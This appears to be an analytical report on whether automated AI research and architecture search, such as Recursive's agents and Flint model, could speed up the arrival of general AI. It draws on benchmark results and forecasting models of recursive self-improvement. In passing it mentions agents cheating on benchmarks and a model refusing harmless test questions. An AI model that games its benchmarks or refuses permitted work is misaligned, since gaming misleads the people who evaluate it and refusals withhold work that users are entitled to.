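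These savings are substantial, but they mostly lower the cost of running a model on long texts. They are much weaker evidence about the cost of training a more capable model. Canon layers do reduce training compute, but their 1.4-fold gain is equivalent to less than three months of growth in the compute used for frontier training runs.

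## Companies that have put hundreds of millions into automated AI research

Recursive, a company that the AI researcher Richard Socher founded with former research leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories, is the nearest thing to a direct test of the claim. Its agents propose, test and choose experiments in a loop. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reports that the company emerged in May 2026 with $650 million and employs about 25 people. In July it committed about $410 million, nearly two-thirds of that sum, to a single multi-year computing contract with Amazon's cloud business.

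At the rate in the worked example, $410 million buys about 1.8e26 FLOP. That would pay for 1.8 million trials of 1e20 FLOP each, or about 7 percent of one training run at 2.5e27 FLOP. The contract is worth more than MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research compute in a year, but Anthropic spends that much on all its computing in under four days. Recursive is therefore unusual for how it spends its money. Socher told reporters that the company cares "less about headcount and more about agent count", and Dina reports that the company considers this the smallest contract of its kind that it will sign.

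It is still an imperfect test. The contract runs for years, while the strong form of the claim is that general AI would arrive within months. The money also pays for work on data, training methods and chip code.

### The case for searching over everything

Amazon's announcement of the contract (2026) lists AI-generating algorithms among the founding team's earlier work. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) introduced the idea, proposing that researchers build an algorithm that learns how to produce general AI instead of designing general AI by hand. Jeff Clune uses "general AI" to mean AI roughly as smart as people or smarter.

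Clune divides the work into three parts. A program would search for architectures, as in the experiments already described. It would also search for learning algorithms, the rules by which a network changes with experience, instead of using hand-written ones. And it would generate training environments that keep giving the networks problems of a useful difficulty. Clune considers this last part the hardest and least studied. His group had just published a first step, a program that generates obstacle courses while training simulated walkers to cross them.

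His main argument against designing AI by hand is that the parts have to work together. He lists dozens of inventions that general AI might need, from memory to planning, and expects many more to be missing. Each has several versions, and a version that works well with some parts may work badly with others. The overlapping gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured in the transformer are good evidence for this. A program that tests whole systems measures such interactions automatically, although the tests still take compute.

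Clune also argues from the history of computer vision, where researchers first programmed the whole system, then let it learn how to combine features they had designed, and finally let it learn the features too. He expected the same to happen to the design of learning systems, and cited the image classifiers that evolutionary search had found at Google. Those classifiers are weak support, since they beat human designs only narrowly, and people designed the transformer.

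His remaining objection to the manual path was social. Putting all the parts together might take something like the Apollo program, but researchers worked in small teams that published a few papers a year. He acknowledged that this could change, and it has. The leading companies now devote very large teams and billions of dollars to a single line of models.

Clune thought, with "high uncertainty", that his path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first. He cited evolution as proof that such an algorithm can work, but acknowledged that it took "unfathomable amounts of computation". He treated how to get the same result with far less as an open question. Nothing in the proposal suggests that $500 million would be enough.

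Socher argues that "AI is code, and AI can code," so if a system can improve the code that makes AI, each improvement helps with the next and the advantage compounds. In a July 2026 talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, he described the eventual goal as a "Eureka machine" that would make nearly all of humanity's future inventions. GV, one of the two investors that led the funding round, writes in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the first goal is a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs", working first on AI itself.

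Four of Recursive's employees wrote an earlier paper with Clune on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program and tests the result. It keeps an archive of past versions, including some that score worse than the best, and can start a new attempt from any of them. The archive addresses a weakness that Safdar and Saadeldin found in their own agent, which got stuck because it kept only changes that raised the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the tools and instructions around its language model but did not retrain the model itself.

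### Three records in June

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the system's first results, on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score | Earlier record | Recursive | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | prediction error after five minutes of training, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% lower |
| NanoGPT speedrun | seconds to reach a fixed prediction error | 79.7 | 77.5 | 2.8% less time |
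| SOL-ExecBench | average score on 235 kernels, where 1.0 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% of the remaining gap closed |

The NanoChat record is the most relevant to architecture search. The earlier record came from a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked on Karpathy's five-minute task. Before comparing, Recursive removed some minor cheats from that project's best entry and averaged its score over ten runs. The recipe from Recursive's own system reached the quality of Karpathy's first overnight result about 1.3 times as fast as that entry. It changed the architecture, including the attention mechanism, along with the optimizer, training schedule and compiler settings. One of the largest gains came from a richer memory for the most recent text.

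Recursive also ran the system from a much worse starting point, a plain transformer with a standard optimizer. The error fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, just beating the public project. This improvement is impressive, but the company points out that the language models behind its agents may already have been trained on many of the public techniques. The result is also 0.0235 worse than the one from the better starting point, a gap nearly as large as the whole margin of the record. Either the second search had less time or money, or a search's starting point still affects its result, as Ofer expected of local searches.

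The speedrun record is easier to price. Based on METR's estimate of the cost of human labor, an improvement of 2.8 percent is worth about $7,000. This improvement is nearly twice what Opus 4.8 achieved for about $10,000 in METR's test, and Recursive started from a faster record. But Amazon's announcement exaggerates when it says these results outpace "years of community-driven optimization". The last 2.2 seconds account for less than 1 percent of the total speedup since 2024 on a logarithmic scale.

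The improved kernels let chips do the same arithmetic faster. That lowers the cost of every later experiment, which is part of the compounding Socher describes, but it doesn't change the network's design.

Recursive chose these benchmarks because they have clear scores, little random variation and fast feedback, and because it could protect them against cheating. A search for general AI would have none of these advantages. A five-minute contest also favors designs that learn fastest at the start.

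### Flint

In October Recursive released Flint, a complete coding model that is free and runs on a laptop. It is better evidence of what Recursive's automated system can do at a useful size. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and agents built the model from scratch in under four months, and the system helped with nearly every stage.

One of those stages was an architecture search in the strict sense. Flint is a mixture-of-experts model, and the search began with a design that had 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active on each token. The system varied the width of the network and the arrangement of the experts to find a model that would run faster on a laptop without getting worse at coding. It chose a design with 40 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active. The Chinese news report *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨, 2026) gives the layout as 256 experts,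 of which each token uses six, plus one that every token uses.

The one architecture search that Recursive has described in a finished model only adjusted a few numbers within the mixture-of-experts design, which people had already invented. If there were ten options for each of three numbers, there would be 1,000 candidates, and testing them all at 1e20 FLOP each would cost about $225,000. So the search probably used very little of Recursive's budget.

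Flint is strong for its size. 杨 reports a score of 89.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro v2, a test of difficult software tasks. Recursive finds that Flint beats other mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on coding by agents. It also finds that Flint rivals models with 25 to 40 billion parameters that use every parameter on every token, while running more than five times as fast.

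Much of that speed came after training. The system compressed the finished model to about four bits per number, including the output layer, which developers usually leave at higher precision. To recover the lost accuracy, it trained the compressed model to imitate the original, and found a way to do this in nearly half the usual number of steps. The compressed version scores within 0.7 points of the original. Constantin (2026) reports in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that compression made the model 71 percent smaller, which would take it from about 80 gigabytes to 23. Constantin also reports that Nvidia, an investor in Recursive, found that the company's custom code made Flint 55 percent faster on one of Nvidia's machines. That figure concerns the code, not the architecture.

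Flint is good evidence that automated research can help a small team build a competitive product quickly, but much weaker evidence of self-improvement. Recursive wants "a research process that improves with each model it produces", but it advises Flint's users to break complex work into smaller tasks with explicit instructions, because Flint needs more guidance than larger closed models. Those models would presumably also be better researchers than Flint. If Recursive's agents run on other companies' models, its system will improve whenever those models do, and an outsider could easily mistake that for self-improvement.

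Recursive has not disclosed how much compute the June records took, so nobody can tell whether the speedrun record cost more or less than the $7,000 of human work it replaced. The company also has not said how many runs failed or how many designs it tested for Flint, and it has not shown how its NanoChat architecture performs in larger models.

Flint's own training used little compute. Training 2.5 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, a generous guess, would take 4.5e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million at the rate in the worked example. That is less than 1/5,000 of the compute the trend implies for a frontier model in 2026.

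### Other companies making similar bets

*本周AI项目推荐｜Mirendil、INT21、rekursiv.ai ……最热门RSI 公司都在“自我改进”什么* (樊, 2026), a Chinese survey of start-ups, describes self-improving AI as the most crowded field for new AI companies this year. One company in this field is Core Automation, which Jerry Tworek founded in March after working on GPT-4 and the reasoning models o1 and o3 at OpenAI.

A company can pursue self-improvement, or an alternative to today's language models, without searching over architectures. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly sought about $1 billion in early 2026. Silver plans to have AI learn from its own experience through reinforcement learning instead of from human text. In Clune's terms, this approach focuses on learning algorithms and environments. If it succeeded, it would show that one large investment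 in a different method can pay off, but it would provide little evidence about architecture search. Recursive's work on Flint and NanoChat is more relevant to the claim because a program did choose between network designs.

### What would count for or against the bet

Supporters have a reasonable case that more computing will help Recursive in particular. Jason Bennett, who runs Amazon's business with start-ups, argues that running research loops in parallel can turn months of work into days. Amazon is selling the computers, but his argument is sound for experiments that don't depend on one another, though weaker for a search in which each result guides the next choice.

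The skeptics' best evidence is that agents have so far been better at combining known methods than at inventing new ones. Prime Intellect suspected that its agents lacked ideas because they concentrated on improvements people had already posted, but removing their internet access did not lead to fundamentally new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an Epoch AI report on a test called InnovationEval, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence.

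*The Reality of Recursive Improvement* takes a position between the two. It predicts that AI will speed up AI research through many specialized tools that people combine into automated workflows, and it rejects the idea of one system rewriting itself into superintelligence. Flint fits this description well, because its gains came from separate work on data, training, compression and chip code, with people involved throughout.

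Recursive has announced few deadlines. A daily.dev summary of the May announcement mentions a "Level 1" autonomous training system planned for mid-2026. The June results arrived on time and were autonomous on narrow tasks, but people were still helping to build Flint in the autumn.

Fairer deadlines can be based on the contract. If Recursive spends the $410 million evenly over three years, it will pass $100 million, the bottom of the range in the claim, around April 2027. The strong form of the claim allows some months after that for results. It would be strongly supported if, by the end of 2027, the system had found a design that does most intellectual work with a small fraction of the compute rivals use. General AI built with roughly the same methods and compute as everyone else's would not be strong support, since the search would have added little. If Recursive has spent the money by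 then and still reports gains of only a few percent on small benchmarks, the strong form will have failed its closest test so far.

A suitable target for the weak form is an architecture from the system that needs half the training compute of the best human design in runs of at least 1e23 FLOP. Other developers would have to confirm the saving by the same date. A pair of such runs costs about $450,000, which Recursive can easily afford. Adoption by a leading open-weight developer, as happened with Muon, would be even better evidence.

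Socher's claim about compounding needs a different test. Recursive could run successive versions of its system on the same new task, with the same budget and the same underlying language model. If the advantage compounds, each version should gain more than the last. A company might keep a very valuable discovery secret, but one that has to raise money for larger contracts has a strong reason to publish evidence of compounding.

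## What forecasting models make of experiment spending

It will take at least another year to judge Recursive's bet. Forecasting models give a rougher answer sooner by estimating how research spending improves algorithms and how better algorithms bring general AI closer. They treat an architecture search as ordinary research spending.

### From a compute requirement to a date

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents an early model of this kind. It forecasts AGI, defined as AI that could readily do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that companies would profit from using the AI and could reorganize their work around it within a year. This is a higher standard than being able to do most intellectual work.

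The model starts with the compute that would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods. Davidson's best guess, based on Cotra's biological estimates, is 1e36 FLOP. He thinks 1e32 FLOP would be enough for AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, measured by economic value. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Epoch AI's later GATE model sets its training requirement by the same method.

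The second step projects the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of training algorithms compared with 2020. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, each FLOP counts as ten.

The third step adds feedback. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the research on algorithms and chips and enlarges the economy that pays for training. If AI does half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labor on the automated half could raise output to at most eight times the original level, because the remaining tasks would limit it.

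With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI goes from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about 12 years without this feedback and 5 years with it. In his 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median date for full automation was 2043, with a 10 percent chance by late 2029 and a 10 percent chance of 2100 or later.

Davidson's assumed rate of software progress now looks much too low. Davidson deliberately chose a cautious rate, with efficiency doubling every two and a half years, which would make software about five times as efficient in 2026 as in 2020. At the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues measured, it would be about 730 times as efficient, and a run of 2.5e27 FLOP would count as 1.8e30 FLOP with 2020 software. At tenfold a year, Ho's more recent best guess, the same run would count as 2.5e33 FLOP. The model's threshold for automating 20 percent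 of tasks lies between these two totals, and far from both.

The model can't represent the strong form of the claim, because it assumes that AI improves smoothly with research and that AGI comes from scaling up current methods. Davidson separately estimated about a 6 percent chance of a jump of more than ten years' progress around the human level. That estimate covers jumps from any cause, so one caused by a single architecture search would be less likely.

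### What ten times the experiments buys

To see what extra experiments add, a model needs a research production function, which relates the inputs of research to the rate of progress. The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

| Symbol | Meaning |
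|---|---|
| A | quality of algorithms; doubling it has the same effect as doubling compute |
| Ȧ | how fast A increases |
| θ | a constant that sets the overall productivity of research |
| φ | how past progress affects new progress; below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort |
| F | research effort, which combines compute and labor |
| K | compute for experiments |
| L | researchers' labor, by people or AI |
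| γ | the weight of compute in research effort, from 0 to 1 |
| σ | how easily compute and labor can replace each other |
| λ | the penalty for working in parallel |

The last symbol, λ, reflects duplicated work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. When λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

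Suppose a company starts with one unit each of compute and labor, weighted equally (γ = 0.5) and with no parallel penalty (λ = 1). It then increases experiment compute tenfold and hires nobody.

If σ is 2.58, compute can easily replace labor. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.612, and 10^0.612 is 4.1, so

F = (0.5 × 4.1 + 0.5)^(1/0.612) = 4.6

Progress becomes 4.6 times as fast. If σ is 0.1, each input is nearly useless without more of the other. The exponent is −9, the compute term almost vanishes, and

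F = 0.5^(−1/9) = 1.08

Running ten times as many experiments then speeds up progress by only 8 percent, because the same researchers can't make use of the extra ones. With λ at 0.5, the two speedups shrink to 2.1-fold and 4 percent.

### Whether experiments limit AI researchers

The same formula is central to a dispute about AI that does research. A company could multiply its AI researchers by running more copies, but every copy would need chips for its experiments. If experiment compute is fixed, adding researchers could raise the rate of progress without limit when σ is above 1, but only up to a limit when σ is below 1. In the example, that limit is double the original rate at σ = 0.5 and 8 percent above it at σ = 0.1.

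Both possibilities are plausible. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments and run them on smaller models, so labor can replace some compute. But researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and the decisive tests may be large.

Whitfill and Wu work out when AI researchers could cause explosive progress without more chips. If σ is above 1, explosive progress requires φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1, meaning that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. Progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

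They estimated σ from how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of compute to staff when compute became cheaper relative to wages, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Their first version gives σ = 2.58, which implies that compute and labor easily replace each other. Their second gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that the two can hardly replace each other.

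The answers conflict because the two versions measure compute differently. The first counts FLOP. The price of a FLOP fell far relative to wages, and companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can replace another.

The second version counts near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by the compute used to train the company's models. The price of each such experiment rose as training runs grew, recently by about 3.4-fold a year. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which is what one would expect if researchers could not do without them.

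Neither estimate is reliable. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first estimate were correct.

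Barnett's finding that the compute needed to develop an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year suggests that the truth lies between the two. Useful experiments got larger, but only half as fast as frontier training runs. AI researchers could also ease the limit by learning more from small trials. The rapid rise in experimental efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured suggests this is possible, at least on short tasks.

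The second version is much less favorable to a one-off search. If trials a thousandth the size of a 2.5e27-FLOP run are informative enough, $500 million pays for 88 experiments. A year later, the same sum would buy about 26. A company would have to increase its budget 3.4-fold every year to keep running the same number of experiments. In the first version, the budget keeps its value because only the number of FLOP matters.

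Davidson's 2023 model already included a limit of this kind, with experiment compute in the role that machinery has in the wider economy. He still thought it more likely than not that algorithmic progress would keep accelerating once AGI existed. He argued that companies could by then run enough copies of it to increase software research labor more than tenfold. Even if expensive experiments slowed progress, he expected AI far beyond human ability within a year of AGI. This was a judgment he made before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates.

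A 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek adds that compute need not stay fixed. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips to run experiments that improve AI further. This is a good argument over several years, and the growth in AI companies' budgets supports it. It is a weaker argument that progress could explode within months, since data centers take about two years to build.

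### One search or steady spending

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use that framework to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their simplest version it requires that

return to research × extra research effort per gain in capability × gain in capability per gain in algorithms > 1

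The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have been tripling every year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the third term at 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

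They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent, based on a report from Anthropic's engineers that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained about 16 points. A gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, is roughly fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If the true speedup was twofold, each point added only about 4 percent. But they expect the effect of each point to be rising.

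The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return. The calculation can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in late 2026.

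Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help least where results are expensive to check, and they give architecture as an example. They also show why the gains from improving one part of a system can run out. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If a search finds a way to run one of them with almost no compute, total efficiency only about doubles, and further gains have to come from the other.

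A return of 1 gives a rough estimate of how much a one-off search would improve algorithms. One way to get that return is to set λ = 1 and φ = 0, which makes the quality of algorithms proportional to the total research effort so far. OpenAI and Anthropic spent at least $21 billion on research compute between 2024 and mid-2026. If that were all the research ever done, another $500 million would improve algorithms by 2.4 percent, or about eight days of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year.

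This lead would also fade. If total research effort triples over the next year, the extra $500 million would be only 0.8 percent of it, and the lead would shrink to less than three days. A company that permanently spent 2.4 percent more would keep its eight-day lead but not extend it. Davidson's model gives a similar lead of about ten days, based on his estimate that each doubling of total spending on software research brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

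All of this assumes that a search is as productive per dollar as other research. To bring progress forward by a year, a search would have to triple the quality of algorithms, which would take about $42 billion of ordinary research. A $500 million search would therefore need to be about 84 times as productive per dollar. Primer shows that a cheap search can repay its cost many times over, but no published search has come close to advancing the whole field by a year.

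### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Forecasts of general AI now depend mostly on how soon AI can do AI research, and each has its own milestone. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) states its milestone and predicted date in its title. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, starts with the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

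The group's forecast dates moved earlier throughout the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Halstead's median was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that it would take until October 2070 or later.

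*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

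| Milestone | What it means | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | could readily do nearly all cognitive tasks | median 2043 | 2023 |
| 99% automation of AI research | AI does nearly all the work of improving AI | about 2032 | February 2026 |
| Automated coder | worth more to a company than its human software engineers | medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | August 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | worth more to a company than the best human researchers working without AI | likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
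| Top-expert-dominating AI | better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

*The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.*

The last milestone is closest to this report's definition of general AI, though stricter. The November dates depend heavily on METR's estimate, which METR said could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Lifland and colleagues also wrote quickly and couldn't determine why their earlier model had been wrong.

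The estimate also bears on the dispute about experiments. If it is right, either σ is well above zero or AI is also getting more out of each experiment. In the earlier example, where labor and compute have equal weight, extra labor alone can speed up progress by at most 8 percent when σ is 0.1, so a 1.7-fold speedup would be impossible. That speedup would take 5.7 times as much research labor at σ = 0.5 and 2.9 times as much at σ = 1.

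These forecasts predict that AI will speed up all kinds of research, as it has begun to do. None of them relies on a giant architecture search.

### How past forecasts compare with current AI

The record of recent forecasts is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

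Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. He had also put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematics questions, by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. The median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem that hard in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

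Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points but were fairly close on most other tests. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

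AI's remaining failures are often on much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 85.8 percent of the groups.

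Small differences in accuracy become large ones under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. Reliability matters for general AI because real work has many steps. A system that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes 50 steps without an error only about 36 percent of the time.

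These scores don't show that people are more reliable. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The people they tested were right 90.8 percent of the time on the original question in each group, and nobody asked them to answer it repeatedly. If errors were independent, someone with that accuracy on every variant would get all four right on a single pass only about 68 percent of the time.

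People and models struggle with different things, however. People did worst on mathematics and logic, while 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure from 55.1 to 97.5 percent for mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent for vision. A better image-processing architecture might help, but the test doesn't show whether the problem is architecture, data or training.

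### If architecture search cost a tenth as much

None of these models varies the price of architecture search. The closest substitute is the amount of compute needed to train AGI, which Davidson ranks as the input that most affects how quickly AI goes from automating 20 percent of tasks to automating all of them. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the model's analysis of which inputs matter most "superficial", so the ranking is only a rough guide.

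In Davidson's main examples, AGI arrives in 2038 if training takes about 1e33 FLOP, in 2044 if it takes 1e36 and in 2050 if it takes 1e39. Each tenfold reduction therefore brings the date forward by two years, although he also changed the gap between partial and full automation from one example to the next. In his simulations, lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude moved the median date at a similar rate, from 2043 to late 2033.

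The shift would be smaller at the pace of recent years. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a tenfold saving equals about ten months of progress.

Making the search ten times cheaper would save much less than making training ten times cheaper, because architecture is only part of research. The table assumes that the return to research is 1, the fall in price is permanent, and extra trials are as useful as earlier ones.

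| What becomes ten times cheaper | Gain in research effort | Earlier date at Davidson's rate | Earlier date at recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, 3% of research spending, with no extra trials | 2.8% | 9 days | 4 days |
| The same, with ten times as many trials | 27% | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| Architecture search, 10% of research spending, with ten times as many trials | 90% | 7 months | 3 months |
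| All AI research | tenfold | 2 years | 10 months |

In the first row, the company runs the same search as before and spends the savings on other research. The larger shifts would take time. If total research effort triples in a year, a third of it dates from before the price fell, so only about two-thirds of the gain would arrive by the end of that year.

The extra trials would probably also be less useful than the first ones, since agents and older search programs both tended to make slower progress as they continued. In METR's sensitivity analysis, faster diminishing returns and slower automation delay the forecast most. If the return to research were 0.5 instead of 1, every shift in the table would be half as long.
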